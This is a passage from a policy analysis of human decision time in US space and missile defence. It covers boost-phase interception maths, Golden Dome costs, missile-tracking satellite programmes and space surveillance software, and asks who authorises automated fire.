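The slow approach leaves plenty of time for approval, including calls to lawyers, allies and the other satellite's owner. The figure of 2 hours 47 minutes assumes a straight-line approach. In low orbit, the craft would complete nearly two circuits in that time and follow a curved path relative to its target, but the approach would still take hours. A craft closing at 10 metres per second would have to go unnoticed until it was 100 metres away to leave the geostationary satellite in the article only ten seconds.

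A craft could reach a satellite before people had time to decide on a response, but the cause would be poor observation. In simulations by Han and colleagues, sensors typically detected a 10-metre-per-second burn within 4 minutes, which would leave more than two and a half hours before the craft arrived. Ground telescopes make observations far less often, and the craft could arrive before the next one. Giving a machine the authority to decide would not help if it had no more data than the people. A sensor on the threatened satellite would help both the people and the machine.

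A satellite on a crossing orbit looks much more dangerous, but operators usually know both orbits and can predict the crossing long before it happens. An attacker could turn a near miss into a collision by changing course at the last moment, but a burn of 10 metres per second made 100 seconds before the crossing would move the attacking satellite only 1 km. The attacker would therefore need a much larger burn, or an orbit that already passed within about a kilometre of the target, which operators could have noticed earlier.

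A missile fired from the ground at a satellite in low orbit is a harder case. Detecting the launch and working out its direction takes about a minute, which leaves between one and five minutes to respond. Waiting also makes a manoeuvre less effective. A burn that changes the satellite's speed by 1 metre per second shifts it 180 metres in three minutes but only 60 metres in one, and a missile that steers itself can correct for part of the shift. An officer on duty could approve a manoeuvre that planners had already prepared, but there wouldn't be time to consult several headquarters. If the satellite is out of contact during those minutes, it must act by itself or do nothing.

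Laser beams and jamming signals reach their target at the speed of light, so they give no warning. A sensor that needs protection from a laser therefore has to close its shutter automatically.

### One missile in its boost phase

The claim that people are too slow is strongest for weapons that would hit a long-range missile while its engines are still burning. The American Physical Society, the main American association of physicists, has studied these weapons twice. Its first study, *Report of the American Physical Society Study Group on Boost-Phase Intercept Systems* (Barton, Falcone and colleagues, 2004), released in 2003, put the burn time of an intercontinental missile at roughly three minutes for solid fuel and four for liquid. Its second, *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), applies similar methods to two of North Korea's current missiles.

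The defence has to detect, track and intercept the missile while its engine is still burning. Both studies allow for clouds that hide the missile at first. Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026) explain in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* that the 2003 group assumed sensors would see the missile only once it had climbed to 7 km, which would take 30 seconds for a solid-fuel missile and 45 for a liquid-fuel one. Working out its direction would take another 15 or 20 seconds respectively, so an interceptor could leave no earlier than 45 seconds after the launch of a solid-fuel missile, or 65 seconds after that of a liquid-fuel one.

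The two groups call any further wait "decision time". Officers would not have all of it for thinking, because it also covers checking whether the object is really an intercontinental missile, refining its path and resolving doubts about whether the defence is working properly.

Take a missile that burns for 180 seconds, a system that needs 45 seconds to detect and track it, and an interceptor 500 km away that averages 4 km per second:

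decision time = 180 − 45 − 500/4 = 10 seconds

The next table repeats the calculation for other distances and burn times. A negative number means the interceptor would arrive that many seconds too late even if the decision took no time.

| Distance to the intercept point | 120-second burn | 180-second burn | 240-second burn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 km | 0 | 60 | 120 |
| 400 km | −25 | 35 | 95 |
| 500 km | −50 | 10 | 70 |
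| 600 km | −75 | −15 | 45 |

Each extra 100 km reduces decision time by 25 seconds, and each second cut from the burn reduces it by one second. Quite small changes can therefore turn the ten seconds into a comfortable minute or make the shot impossible.

The real margins would mostly be smaller. Barton and colleagues found that a missile may reach the speed it needs to hit the United States as early as 40 seconds before burnout, which would reduce the 10-second margin to −30 seconds. An interceptor would also need about 41 seconds to reach 4 km per second at the ten-g acceleration that the second study assumes, and would lose the equivalent of 20 seconds of flight at full speed. For a liquid-fuel missile, detection and tracking take 20 seconds longer than the table allows.

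Automating the early steps with better sensors and software could instead give people more time to decide. If it cut detection and tracking from 45 seconds to 30, the officer in the example would have 25 seconds instead of 10, provided the designers didn't use the saved time for something else. The American Physical Society accepts that machine learning might speed up both tracking and the decision, but notes that nobody has yet quantified the gain.

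Even 25 seconds is short for this judgement. The radar crew in California had 60 seconds just to send its analysis of a detection. In many cases, according to Barton and colleagues, the system could not distinguish an attack from a peaceful space launch and would have to shoot at every rocket not cleared beforehand. Frederick Lamb, a co-chair of the first study, said the defence would have "only seconds to decide" in the most optimistic scenarios, SpaceWar reported. A mistake could also be very serious, because interceptors aimed at a North Korean missile would often have to meet it over China, and those that missed would come down in China or Russia.

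A successful hit may leave the warhead intact and falling short of its target. According to the Arms Control Association's account of the 2003 findings, the interceptor would have to strike within a window of 5 to 20 seconds to keep the warhead from landing on populated areas or neutral countries. For a North Korean missile aimed at the American interior, the window was 10 seconds to keep the payload from falling on Russia, so an officer who waited an extra ten seconds could change which country it landed in.

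People have far more time once the engines stop. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, which is enough to confirm the attack by radar and consult a commander. The final descent through the atmosphere lasts less than a minute, but a commander can authorise interceptor shots in that phase during the half hour before it. Waiting may, however, give the missile time to release decoys. Boost-phase defence avoids much of that problem but leaves much less time to decide.

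### Why decision time costs interceptors

The example above assumed that an interceptor happened to be 500 km away. Like a low-orbit sensor, an interceptor moves at more than 7 km per second and passes through the useful area in a couple of minutes. The defence therefore needs many interceptors to keep one in range at all times.

Lair and colleagues, who work at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, estimate the number with a model that the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller used in 1990. Its first step is to find how far an interceptor can fly in the time between its release and the end of the missile's burn. That distance, *r*, is the radius of the circle it can defend. The model then divides the area of the Earth that the orbits cover by the area of one circle. For missiles that all leave from one spot, this comes to:

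interceptors = missiles × 4 × sin *L* × (*R* / *r*)²

*R* is the Earth's radius, 6,378 km, and *L* is the highest latitude the system covers. If an interceptor leaves 45 seconds into a 180-second burn and flies at 4 km per second, *r* is 540 km. With coverage up to 45 degrees, the defence needs about 395 interceptors to have one in range of a single missile.

Because *r* is squared, each extra second of waiting costs more interceptors than the last.

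| Decision time | Reach of each interceptor | Interceptors needed for one missile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 540 km | 395 |
| 10 seconds | 500 km | 460 |
| 30 seconds | 420 km | 650 |
| 60 seconds | 300 km | 1,280 |

Human approval is therefore physically possible against this missile, but it is expensive because giving a person more time to decide requires more interceptors. Whoever chooses the number of interceptors also determines how long that person has.

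The formula favours the defence because it assumes that interceptors reach full speed instantly and never fail. The American Physical Society's second study accounted for acceleration and got larger numbers. North Korea's liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 burns for 289 seconds, and its solid-fuel Hwasong-18 burns for about 170.

| Attack | Fired almost automatically | With 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
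| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Allowing 30 seconds for a decision increases the required constellation by between a quarter and three-eighths for the slower Hwasong-15, but more than doubles it for the faster Hwasong-18. An interceptor has about 220 seconds to reach a Hwasong-15 and only 120 to reach a Hwasong-18, so the same delay takes up a much larger share of the interceptor's flight time. These figures are minimums because they exclude Alaska and the northern parts of the mainland United States, which the defence could protect only by hitting the missile 10 to 25 seconds sooner.

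Ten missiles launched together require ten times as many interceptors as one. A defence could treat them as single attacks if it knew the launches would be at least 200 seconds or so apart, because orbital motion brings fresh interceptors over the launch site in about that time. An attacker therefore has a strong reason to launch them together.

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that Golden Dome would need 7,800 satellites to engage ten intercontinental missiles launched almost together, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). CBO did not state how much time it allowed between a missile's launch and the interceptor's release. Lair and colleagues tried to reproduce the satellite count and inferred that CBO had probably allowed about 15 seconds, a schedule with "functionally no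 decision time". If they are right, the interceptors, which make up about 60% of CBO's $1.2 trillion estimate, are priced for a system in which nobody approves the shots.

Allowing 30 seconds for a human decision when defending against ten Hwasong-18s would require 20,000 extra interceptors. With one interceptor on each satellite, and at the $22 million per satellite that the budget office assumed, these would cost $440 billion. Satellites this low last about five years, so this expense would recur. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, says the office's estimate does not reflect current plans, according to Defense One's *Golden Dome defenders push back on $1.2T cost estimate* (2026). He also told Congress that he would not produce boost-phase interceptors if they proved unaffordable, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. This pressure on spending gives the programme a strong reason to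 cut the decision time, which would reduce the number of satellites without changing the promised coverage.

An attacker can also shorten the time available for a human decision by building missiles that burn faster. For four missiles that burn for 100 seconds, Lair and colleagues calculate that the defence would need 3,830 interceptors if they were released after 15 seconds and 9,141 if they were released after 45. They chose this missile to show how much burn time matters, and do not claim that North Korea could build it now. Barton and colleagues were more pessimistic. They judged it practically impossible for any interceptor rocket to reach a missile that burned for two minutes or less, so removing the human decision would not make the defence work against such a missile.

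### Many missiles at once

In a larger attack, the defence also has to choose which interceptor goes after which missile. With 20 of each, the first interceptor can take any of 20 missiles, the second any of the remaining 19, and so on, so there are 20 × 19 × … × 1, or about 2.4 × 10^18, ways to pair them. A computer that checked a billion of these a second would need 77 years to try them all.

Assigning interceptors to missiles is the same kind of problem as matching detections to tracks, but it uses the chance of a hit instead of the distance between a detection and a track's predicted position. Suppose interceptor A has a 90% chance of hitting missile 1 and an 80% chance of hitting missile 2, while interceptor B has chances of 80% and 10%. Choosing the best single shot first sends A after missile 1 and leaves B with its 10% shot at missile 2, which destroys 1.0 missiles on average. Swapping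 the targets raises the average to 1.6.

Software can find the better plan by running an auction. Both interceptors do best against missile 1, so the program puts a price on it and raises the price until each interceptor has a different best target. At a price of 0.2, missile 1 is worth 0.7 to A, less than the 0.8 for missile 2. Missile 1 is still the better target for B, at 0.6 against 0.1. No other pairing can beat this one, because the prices lower the total value of every full pairing by the same amount.

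The Hungarian method, an older algorithm for the same problem, takes thousands of steps for 20 interceptors and about a billion for 1,000, because the number of steps grows roughly with the cube of the number of interceptors. An ordinary computer solves the 20-interceptor problem in well under a millisecond.

Assigning interceptors to missiles gets harder if several interceptors can go after one missile. Two interceptors with independent 70% chances of hitting the same missile have a combined chance of 91%, so the value of the second depends on where the first was sent. No known method is guaranteed to find the best plan quickly for every large problem, so software is usually designed to find a good one. However fast the plan is, it will send interceptors after any decoy rockets launched alongside the real missiles unless an earlier step has identified the decoys.

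*Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026), an article that supports Golden Dome, argues that an attack with hundreds of launches would leave no time for a human decision on each shot. The arithmetic supports this for boost-phase interception, since ten seconds divided among 20 shots is half a second each. Individual vetoes would also be of limited use, because removing one pairing may change the best choice for all the others. But an officer could still approve or reject the whole plan, which need not take longer than approving one shot. The burn time, rather than the size of the attack, determines whether there is time for that approval.

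People can also set much of the plan beforehand. They can decide how many interceptors to send after each missile and how many to hold back, what level of certainty to require before the system fires, which launch areas it may engage, and which announced space launches it must leave alone. They can give some missiles a higher value than others, which the algorithm will factor into its choices. But they could not tell it to protect cities before military bases, because during the boost phase the defence generally doesn't know where a missile is going. The values would have to depend on something visible early, such as the launch site or missile type.

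Guetlein has said that Golden Dome's command system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as the threat accelerates, according to Gopalaswamy and Dant. This makes sense for the number of shots, which rises in a large attack, but not for the time available for each one, because a missile burns just as fast in peacetime. An officer would have the same few seconds to respond to a single Hwasong-18 launched without warning in peacetime as to one launched in a war. To keep a person in the loop, the United States would have to buy the extra interceptors or risk missing the boost phase and rely on later defences. Switching to automatic firing once missiles are in the air would be too late for the first of them, so someone would have to order the switch before any launch, based only on warning signs.

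## Satellites that warn of missiles and track them

American satellites already detect missile launches over almost the whole Earth, and ground crews handle their reports day and night. Tracking a missile after its engines stop, precisely enough to aim an interceptor at it, had only reached the test stage by the end of November 2026. Weapons to destroy missiles from orbit were still at the contract and prototype stage. The newest systems have the least published evidence on performance, and they are also the ones officials most want to automate.

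### The satellites in service

The Defense Support Program ended in September 2026, when the Space Force moved its last two satellites into a graveyard orbit. The programme grew to 23 satellites, the last launched in 2007 (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). The United States built them to detect a Soviet first strike, but also used them to detect shorter-range missiles in Iraq during the 1991 Gulf War. Their infrared sensors responded to heat from any source, so they also picked up forest fires and volcanic eruptions.

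SBIRS now does most of the missile warning and tracking. It uses six geostationary satellites, the last launched in 2022, and sensors that cover the poles. In October 2026 the Space Force was still preparing to field the next generation.

When the software flags an event, the crew needs its position, a record of its brightness over time and, if the source moves, a track. Some events are easy to dismiss. A forest fire stays in one place, and a rocket that rises from a known spaceport at an announced time is probably carrying a satellite. A missile accelerates, climbs and brightens in a way that fits a known class, and a second satellite should detect it too. Brief flashes are harder to identify because they can end before the software has enough frames to form a track. The crew has to decide what the event is before an operator releases a report.

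At the rates Sodders gave in 2023, a potential event appears about every seven minutes, but a real one only about five times a month. Crews must dismiss nearly everything they see, and it is difficult to keep doing so without dismissing a real event.

### Confirmation by a second kind of sensor

The warning system uses ground radar as well as infrared satellites to detect a possible nuclear attack, because infrared evidence is not enough by itself. This practice is called "dual phenomenology" because the two kinds of sensor respond to different physical phenomena. For example, sunlit cloud can cause a false detection by an infrared sensor but has little effect on radar. Since radar and infrared sensors are rarely wrong for the same reason, radar provides better confirmation than a second infrared satellite, which shares some of the first one's weaknesses.

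Confirmation takes time because the Earth's curve hides the missile from the radar at first. A radar 3,000 km away cannot detect a missile until it has climbed to nearly 800 km, a height that an intercontinental missile reaches some minutes after its engines stop. Its flight lasts half an hour, so commanders have time to wait for confirmation.

An interceptor meant to hit the missile in its boost phase cannot wait that long. A radar 1,000 km from the launch site could see the missile once it rose above about 80 km, when its engines might still be burning, but on the schedule in the two physics studies the interceptor would already have been launched. The radar could at best give a reason to call it off. The interceptor would therefore have to be launched on infrared evidence alone, a lower standard of proof than the United States sets for telling its president that a nuclear attack has begun.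 A mistaken interceptor shot is less dangerous than a mistaken retaliation, but someone still has to decide whether the lower standard is acceptable. The Space Force's April 2026 announcement of the interceptor programme does not address the question.

### Tracking a missile that can turn

Software can predict the path of a warhead minutes ahead while it coasts through space, but it cannot do the same for a hypersonic glide vehicle, which steers through the upper atmosphere after its rocket burns out. If the vehicle accelerates sideways at one g, it will be half a kilometre from its predicted position after ten seconds and nearly 18 km away after a minute. A tracker can therefore lose it in any long gap between observations.

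Ground radars also detect a glider late, because it flies low. A radar can detect a warhead at an altitude of 1,000 km from about 3,400 km away, but a glider at 40 km from only about 700 km away, a distance the glider covers in four minutes at 3 km per second. Satellites looking down do not have this problem if enough of them are in low orbit to keep the glider in view.

To fix the glider's position, the defence needs two satellites watching it at once. Suppose each satellite is 2,000 km from the missile and measures its direction to within 50 millionths of a radian, or about 0.003 degrees. Each line of sight is then accurate to about 100 metres at the missile. In the plane of the two lines, the largest error in the position depends on the angle at which they cross:

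error = 100 / (√2 × sin(angle / 2)) metres

| Angle between the two lines of sight | Largest error in the missile's position |
|---|---|
| 90 degrees | 100 m |
| 30 degrees | 270 m |
| 10 degrees | 810 m |
| 5 degrees | 1,620 m |

Two satellites close together give a poor fix on a missile's position, however good their sensors are. Their measurements must also refer to the same instant. A missile moving at 6 km per second travels 600 metres in a tenth of a second, so software must correct for any difference in timing between the two images.

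When several missiles are in flight, lines of sight from different satellites can also cross where there is no missile. If two missiles and two satellites lie close to a single plane, the four lines of sight cross at four points, and only two of those points hold a missile. Ten missiles could produce 100 crossings. Most of the false crossings soon move in ways a missile would not, and a third satellite at a different angle can rule out the rest.

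Before a missile leaves one satellite's view, the network has to pass the track to another satellite. It sends the estimated position and velocity, with their variances, over a laser link. The receiving satellite predicts where the missile should appear, looks there first and tests the detection with a gate. If the detection passes, the track continues under the same label. A two-second delay adds about 20 metres of uncertainty to the position of a glider turning at one g, but a ten-second delay adds half a kilometre. If other missiles are flying nearby, the receiving satellite could then follow the wrong one.

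### What the satellites are meant to do by themselves

The processor that GAO describes forms two-dimensional tracks on each satellite, which is only the first part of this work. The Space Development Agency wants to automate much more. Derek Tournear, then its director, said in 2024 that the network should detect an advanced missile, track it, calculate a firing solution and send that straight to an interceptor. Ferster reported his remarks in *AI Underpins the Pentagon's Space Ambitions*, for a publication run by Kratos, which sells satellite ground systems.

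Tournear expected to need AI mainly to manage the network. Each satellite links to several others, and the links change as the satellites move, so something has to choose the best route for each message. He said that routing would rely on "manually intensive" processing on the ground in Tranche 1, the first operational batch, and that processors in orbit should take over starting with Tranche 2. The choice of route affects how quickly a track arrives but doesn't involve judging whether an object is hostile.

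The agency's technology roadmap goes further and lists automatic target recognition on board satellites from around the end of the decade, which would let the satellites themselves identify what they detect. If a satellite recognised a missile, calculated how to hit it and sent the result directly to an interceptor battery, the first person able to object would be at the battery and would have little time to do so. That person could see the evidence behind the result only if the satellite sent it too.

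Scott Herman of the satellite-imagery company Maxar Intelligence told Ferster that people would still have to check whether the algorithms were working properly. He also thought that building the sensor networks and writing the rules for using them would be harder than developing the AI. The delays since then support his view that building the networks would be hard.

### What is in orbit

| Generation | Tracking satellites | Status at the end of November 2026 |
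|---|---|---|
| Tranche 0 | 8 | In orbit, for demonstrations |
| Tranche 1 | 28, plus 4 missile-defence test satellites | None launched |
| Tranche 2 | 54 | In production |
| Tranche 3 | 108 | On order |

The agency had put 84 Tranche 1 satellites into orbit by 10 October 2026, according to Executive Gov's *SDA Launches Fourth Tranche 1 Plane With Northrop Satellites*. All of them relay data, and Wall (2026), in *SpaceX launches 21 satellites to orbit for the US military*, also counts 84 relay satellites, out of 126 planned. So the United States had two-thirds of the relay network in orbit, but none of the operational low-orbit sensors whose tracks that network is supposed to carry.

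The first tracking launch has slipped by about a year. The agency had planned it for early 2026, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SDA Readies for Prime Time with First Operational Satellite Launch* reported, but the launch tracker OutRocket now lists it for the first half of 2027. Technical problems with the first 42 relay satellites forced the agency to suspend launches until July 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *SDA resumes satellite launch campaign following tech issues* (2026). That month, Space Daily described the laser links between the new satellites as still "dark and unproven". The satellites need those links to hand over tracking from one to the next, so launching the sensors alone would not produce continuous tracks.

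The Space Force is also building a second relay network, the Space Data Network Backbone, under a $2.29 billion contract with SpaceX. According to The Vanguard USA's *Air Force Fast-Tracks Space Data Network Backbone* (2026), the Department of the Air Force said in November that the network would offer regional service by the end of 2026 and global service in 2027, but did not say how many satellites were in orbit.

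*Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion* (Dinner, 2026) reports that the agency ordered the 108 satellites of Tranche 3 in two batches, 72 in December 2025 for $3.5 billion and 36 in July 2026 for $1.75 billion. The agency wants the second batch ready for launch by the end of 2028 and all 108 by the end of 2029. It promises "global stereo coverage", meaning two views of a missile anywhere on Earth.

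Half of the second order goes to Sierra Space for warning and tracking satellites, at up to $44 million each. The other half goes to L3Harris for missile-defence satellites, at up to $53 million each. An average relay satellite costs about $14 million. The two types of sensor do different jobs, since a wide view is better for finding a missile and a narrow one for aiming at it. At a distance of 2,000 km, a row of 4,000 pixels spread over 100 degrees covers nearly 900 metres per pixel, while the same row spread over 20 degrees covers about 175 metres per pixel.

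L3Harris's design follows the Hypersonic and Ballistic Tracking Space Sensor, of which the Missile Defense Agency has two prototypes in orbit. *Pentagon launches six satellites to boost missile tracking capability* (Albon, 2024) reported in February 2024 that the two prototypes had launched with four Tranche 0 satellites. Two months later, *Space Development Agency satellites poised to track first missile test* (Albon, 2024) reported that the Tranche 0 satellites had sent down data but had not yet been in the right place during a missile launch. This is the usual problem with having only a few satellites in low orbit.

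In June 2024 the Missile Defense Agency launched a hypersonic test vehicle from Virginia and announced that, according to initial reports, the two prototypes had collected data on it. The prototypes also took part in a Pacific test in March 2025, in which a destroyer tracked a manoeuvring hypersonic target and simulated firing at it. The tests are good evidence that the sensors can detect such a target when operators know in advance when and where it will fly. The agency's announcements gave no figures for track accuracy or for how often the satellites lost the target, so they do not show whether an interceptor could have relied on the satellites alone.

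### Russia, China and Europe

Far less is public about other countries' systems, and almost nothing about how their crews and software divide the work. Russia launched six satellites of its current warning system, EKS, between 2015 and 2022, and at least one appears to have stopped working. Their highly elliptical orbits keep them high over the northern hemisphere for hours at a time. Russia also has a chain of ground radars, so, like the United States, it can check a satellite warning against radar. But with fewer satellites, it may more often have to judge a launch from a single satellite's view.

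China is building a similar combination of geostationary infrared satellites and large radars, and President Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping. The US Defense Department's 2025 report on Chinese military power says the satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and that a warning reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. If so, processing, checking and passing on the warning takes one and a half to two and a half minutes. That would leave time for a person to look at the data, though the figures do not show whether anyone does.

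European countries depend mainly on the United States for missile warning. France launched two small experimental satellites, Spirale, in 2009, but did not follow them with an operational system. France and Germany agreed in October 2025 to develop one together, and the European Union is paying for design work on another.

### Golden Dome's interceptors and command system

The U.S. Space Force announced in April 2026 that it had signed 20 agreements, worth up to $3.2 billion, with 12 companies to develop space-based interceptors. The interceptors are meant to hit missiles in the boost phase, as they coast through space, and as they glide. The Space Force plans to demonstrate them as part of Golden Dome in 2028. Jamison (2026) reports in *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* that the first flight demonstrations are due in 2027. In its announcement,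 the Space Force called for integrating the interceptors and tracking satellites with artificial intelligence, but did not say which decisions the AI would make.

Companies compete separately for the software that will control the interceptors in orbit. In November, officials dropped SpaceX, Turion Space and General Dynamics Mission Systems from the software competition for performing poorly at the first milestone, according to a Bloomberg report cited in CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*. SpaceX is still competing to build the hardware. The milestone tested initial software and parts such as propulsion systems, so even the companies that passed are some way from a complete prototype.

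The command system that will connect sensors to weapons across Golden Dome is further along. The programme held its first two large tests in the summer of 2026, one in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the programme's vice director, said the tests were meant to validate software and new links between sensors and weapons, and covered the largest distances the programme had tried, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). In November the deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said the command system had "passed with flying colors", according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

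No one has published the standard the system had to meet to pass. The officials did not say how many targets there were, what share the system identified correctly, whether decoys were present, or whether a person approved each simulated or real shot. Gibson said the office wanted to learn "where failure is", which is a sensible aim for early tests but makes a claim of complete success harder to interpret.

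The version due in 2028 may also need less automation than the full system. General Guetlein said in September that it would protect against an attack by a "rogue nation" or one meant to destroy the country's leadership, with the full system to follow by 2035. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests this first version could consist largely of the existing ground-based interceptors in Alaska, plus extra Patriot and other batteries. The Alaskan interceptors hit warheads during the coasting phase of flight, which usually leaves a person time to approve a shot.

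### AI to identify missile threats

The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, asked companies in September 2026 for AI that identifies space and missile threats. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes the project, the Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine, which would combine radar, satellite images, live video and classified reports into alerts, each with a confidence score. The unit says existing tools struggle to tell closely spaced objects apart and to keep their models of threats up to date.

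The software must show a result within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. A five-second delay hardly matters during a warhead's half-hour flight, but it would use up half of the ten-second margin in the boost-phase example. The alerts must support an analyst in the loop, a person on the loop or a fully automated process. The same product could therefore inform a person's decision or trigger an automatic response, and the buyer could switch from one use to the other without replacing it.

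A person who sees "95% confident" can ask how unusual such an attack would be and look for other evidence. But an automated system would compare the score with a threshold, so the score must already reflect how rare real attacks are. Bidders have to show that their software is significantly faster and more accurate than current systems, but Peck mentions no limit on false alarms.

### Who moves the slider

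Guetlein describes Golden Dome as having people approve everything in peacetime and using more automation as a threat accelerates, but he does not define how that change happens. Gopalaswamy and Dant call this "a slider without deciding who moves it". They ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, which engagements the system may then handle on its own, and what happens once an opponent learns what triggers the change. If the system switched to automatic when mobile launchers moved, an opponent could trigger the switch by driving launchers out of their garages, then test how the system reacted to a harmless rocket.

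Advocates of writing and rehearsing rules in advance point to Israel, where a radar detection can set off sirens within seconds without human involvement. The example supports writing the rules early, but rules that work for sirens might be far too permissive for weapons. An unnecessary siren sends people to a shelter for a few minutes, while an unnecessary interceptor could destroy another country's satellite launch or fall on its territory.

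Gopalaswamy and Dant also claim that the government has bought sensors and is buying interceptors but has not yet bought "the decision". This is too sweeping, because a consortium of nine companies is already developing the command system and others are competing to write the interceptor software. Their narrower point about who may authorise automatic fire, and on what evidence, holds up better, because none of the published material on these contracts and tests specifies either.

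Other officials put more weight on speed. Major General Mark Piper, NORAD's deputy director of operations, wants to replace isolated systems that depend on human-speed decisions with an automated network that can respond in milliseconds, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*. Computers may well need to pass data to one another that fast, but the decision to fire doesn't need to be made that quickly, because cutting it from one second to a millisecond would extend an interceptor's reach by only 4 km.

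### Money and timetable

Congress gave Golden Dome nearly $25 billion in 2025, and Holmes said in November 2026 that all of it was under contract. For the 2027 budget year, the Pentagon asked for $398 million through the ordinary budget and another $17.1 billion through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass spending by a simple majority. DefenseScoop reported that Senate appropriators objected to this reliance on one-time money and proposed adding $9.4 billion to the ordinary budget instead. They also asked for an independent estimate of the total cost, which Guetlein puts at $185 billion, less than a sixth of CBO's figure.

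The reconciliation money looked unlikely to arrive. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Defense Daily's *Trump Urges Senate To Move 'Immediately' On $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill* called the prospects for passing a large bill before they take control "tenuous". Temporary funding for the whole government was due to run out on 11 December.

Holmes said she was not concerned about the temporary funding. Later that month, however, the White House asked Congress to let Golden Dome spend at a rate of $5 billion a year under the next stopgap bill and warned that production could not otherwise continue, UA.News reported, citing The Hill. Both statements could be true if existing contracts cover development for now but not the next stage of production. In August, Guetlein had warned more bluntly that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made its funding a priority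 (Novelly, 2026, *'There is no Golden Dome' unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*).

A smaller budget could either reduce or expand the human role. Buying fewer boost-phase interceptors would leave people less time to approve a shot, while buying none would leave mainly the layers that fire late enough for a person to decide.

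## Systems that watch other satellites and react to them

When one satellite slowly approaches another, people usually have hours to respond, far longer than they have against a missile in its boost phase. The hard part is noticing the approach among tens of thousands of objects and working out its purpose. Software does much of the detection, and analysts still judge the purpose. But thousands of commercial satellites already avoid collisions without human approval, and some Space Force officials want military satellites to respond to attacks in the same way.

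### Keeping the catalogue

The Space Force keeps a catalogue of the objects it can track and their orbits. The July 2023 figures in its doctrine add up to about 53,300 objects. The European Space Agency counted about 40,000 in 2025, and the total depends on how well a tracker must know an object's orbit before counting it. Roughly 50,000 is a reasonable figure for 2026.

Radars do most of the tracking in low orbit. A large one at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida makes thousands of observations a day, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF & USSF Almanac 2025* (2025), and since a software update in 1975 it has also been able to track missiles launched from submarines. But a radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so an object's echo is about 1.7 million times weaker from 36,000 km than from 1,000 km. The Space Force therefore relies heavily on telescopes for geostationary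 orbit, including those at three sites that search for small, dim objects. The New Mexico site was the first to receive a new optical sensor system, according to USSF Combat Forces Command.

Telescopes need darkness and a clear sky. A new radar network, the Deep Space Advanced Radar Capability, needs neither, and it combines many antennas into one powerful instrument. Edwards (2026) reports in *Space Force Deploys DARC Early for Space Domain Awareness* that the network has three sites, under an agreement with Australia and Britain, and that the Space Force approved it for early use in September 2025. Edwards adds that it supports "space control kill chains", the steps from finding a target in orbit to attacking it. A catalogued orbit can therefore be used to avoid a satellite or to target it.

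The Space Force also has inspection satellites near geostationary orbit, which can photograph objects that look like a single dot from the ground. It buys data from commercial telescope networks as well.

Software schedules the sensors' observations. It predicts each object's position and how uncertain that position is, then schedules an observation before the uncertainty grows too large. If a geostationary satellite makes a burn of 1 metre per second along its direction of travel, its orbital period changes, and after a day it is about 260 km from its predicted position. A telescope with a view one degree wide covers about 620 km at that distance, so if it points at the predicted position, the satellite will be out of view after roughly 29 hours, and two cloudy nights can be enough to lose it. Satellites that manoeuvre often therefore need far more frequent observations than dead ones.

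### Replacing the old software

The Advanced Tracking and Launch Analysis System (ATLAS), built by the American company L3Harris, now does this work. It combines data from satellites and ground radars, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Long-Delayed Space C2 System Ready for Operations*. Operators use it to match observations to known objects, update orbits, detect manoeuvres and schedule sensors. It is meant to replace the Space Defense Operations Center (SPADOC), whose design dates from the 1970s.

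The Space Force planned to have ATLAS working in 2022. Technical problems delayed it, and in 2023 the official in charge of buying space systems called it one of the service's three most troubled programmes, according to Breaking Defense's *Space Force declares ATLAS space domain awareness software operational* (2025). The Space Force announced on 30 September 2025 that it had accepted the system for operations (U.S. Space Force, 2025).

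Ayre reports in *ATLAS* that over the next six months or so, operators used ATLAS to catalogue more than 1,883 objects, process at least 474 re-entries and generate 22.4 million sets of orbital data. That is about 120,000 sets a day, or two to three for each tracked object. These figures show that ATLAS handles a heavy workload, but not how often it matches an observation to the wrong satellite or misses a manoeuvre.

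The office of the Pentagon's chief weapons tester reported in March 2026 that ATLAS, as tested, lacked the minimum capability needed to shut SPADOC down and had faults typical of an immature system, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Key Space Force C2 Upgrade Still Faces Issues*. The test took place before the Space Force accepted ATLAS, so engineers may have fixed some of the faults since. But when the service accepted ATLAS, it had no date for retiring SPADOC, the system ATLAS was supposed to replace.

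### From a change of orbit to a judgement

Most working satellites follow regular patterns, such as the routine burns that hold a geostationary satellite in position. Software can flag a burn that is too large, comes at the wrong time or sends the satellite towards a neighbour. General Chance Saltzman, then head of the Space Force, wanted machines to do more of this screening because the data overwhelmed his analysts, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Is Testing AI to Automate Ops—and Eyeing More*.

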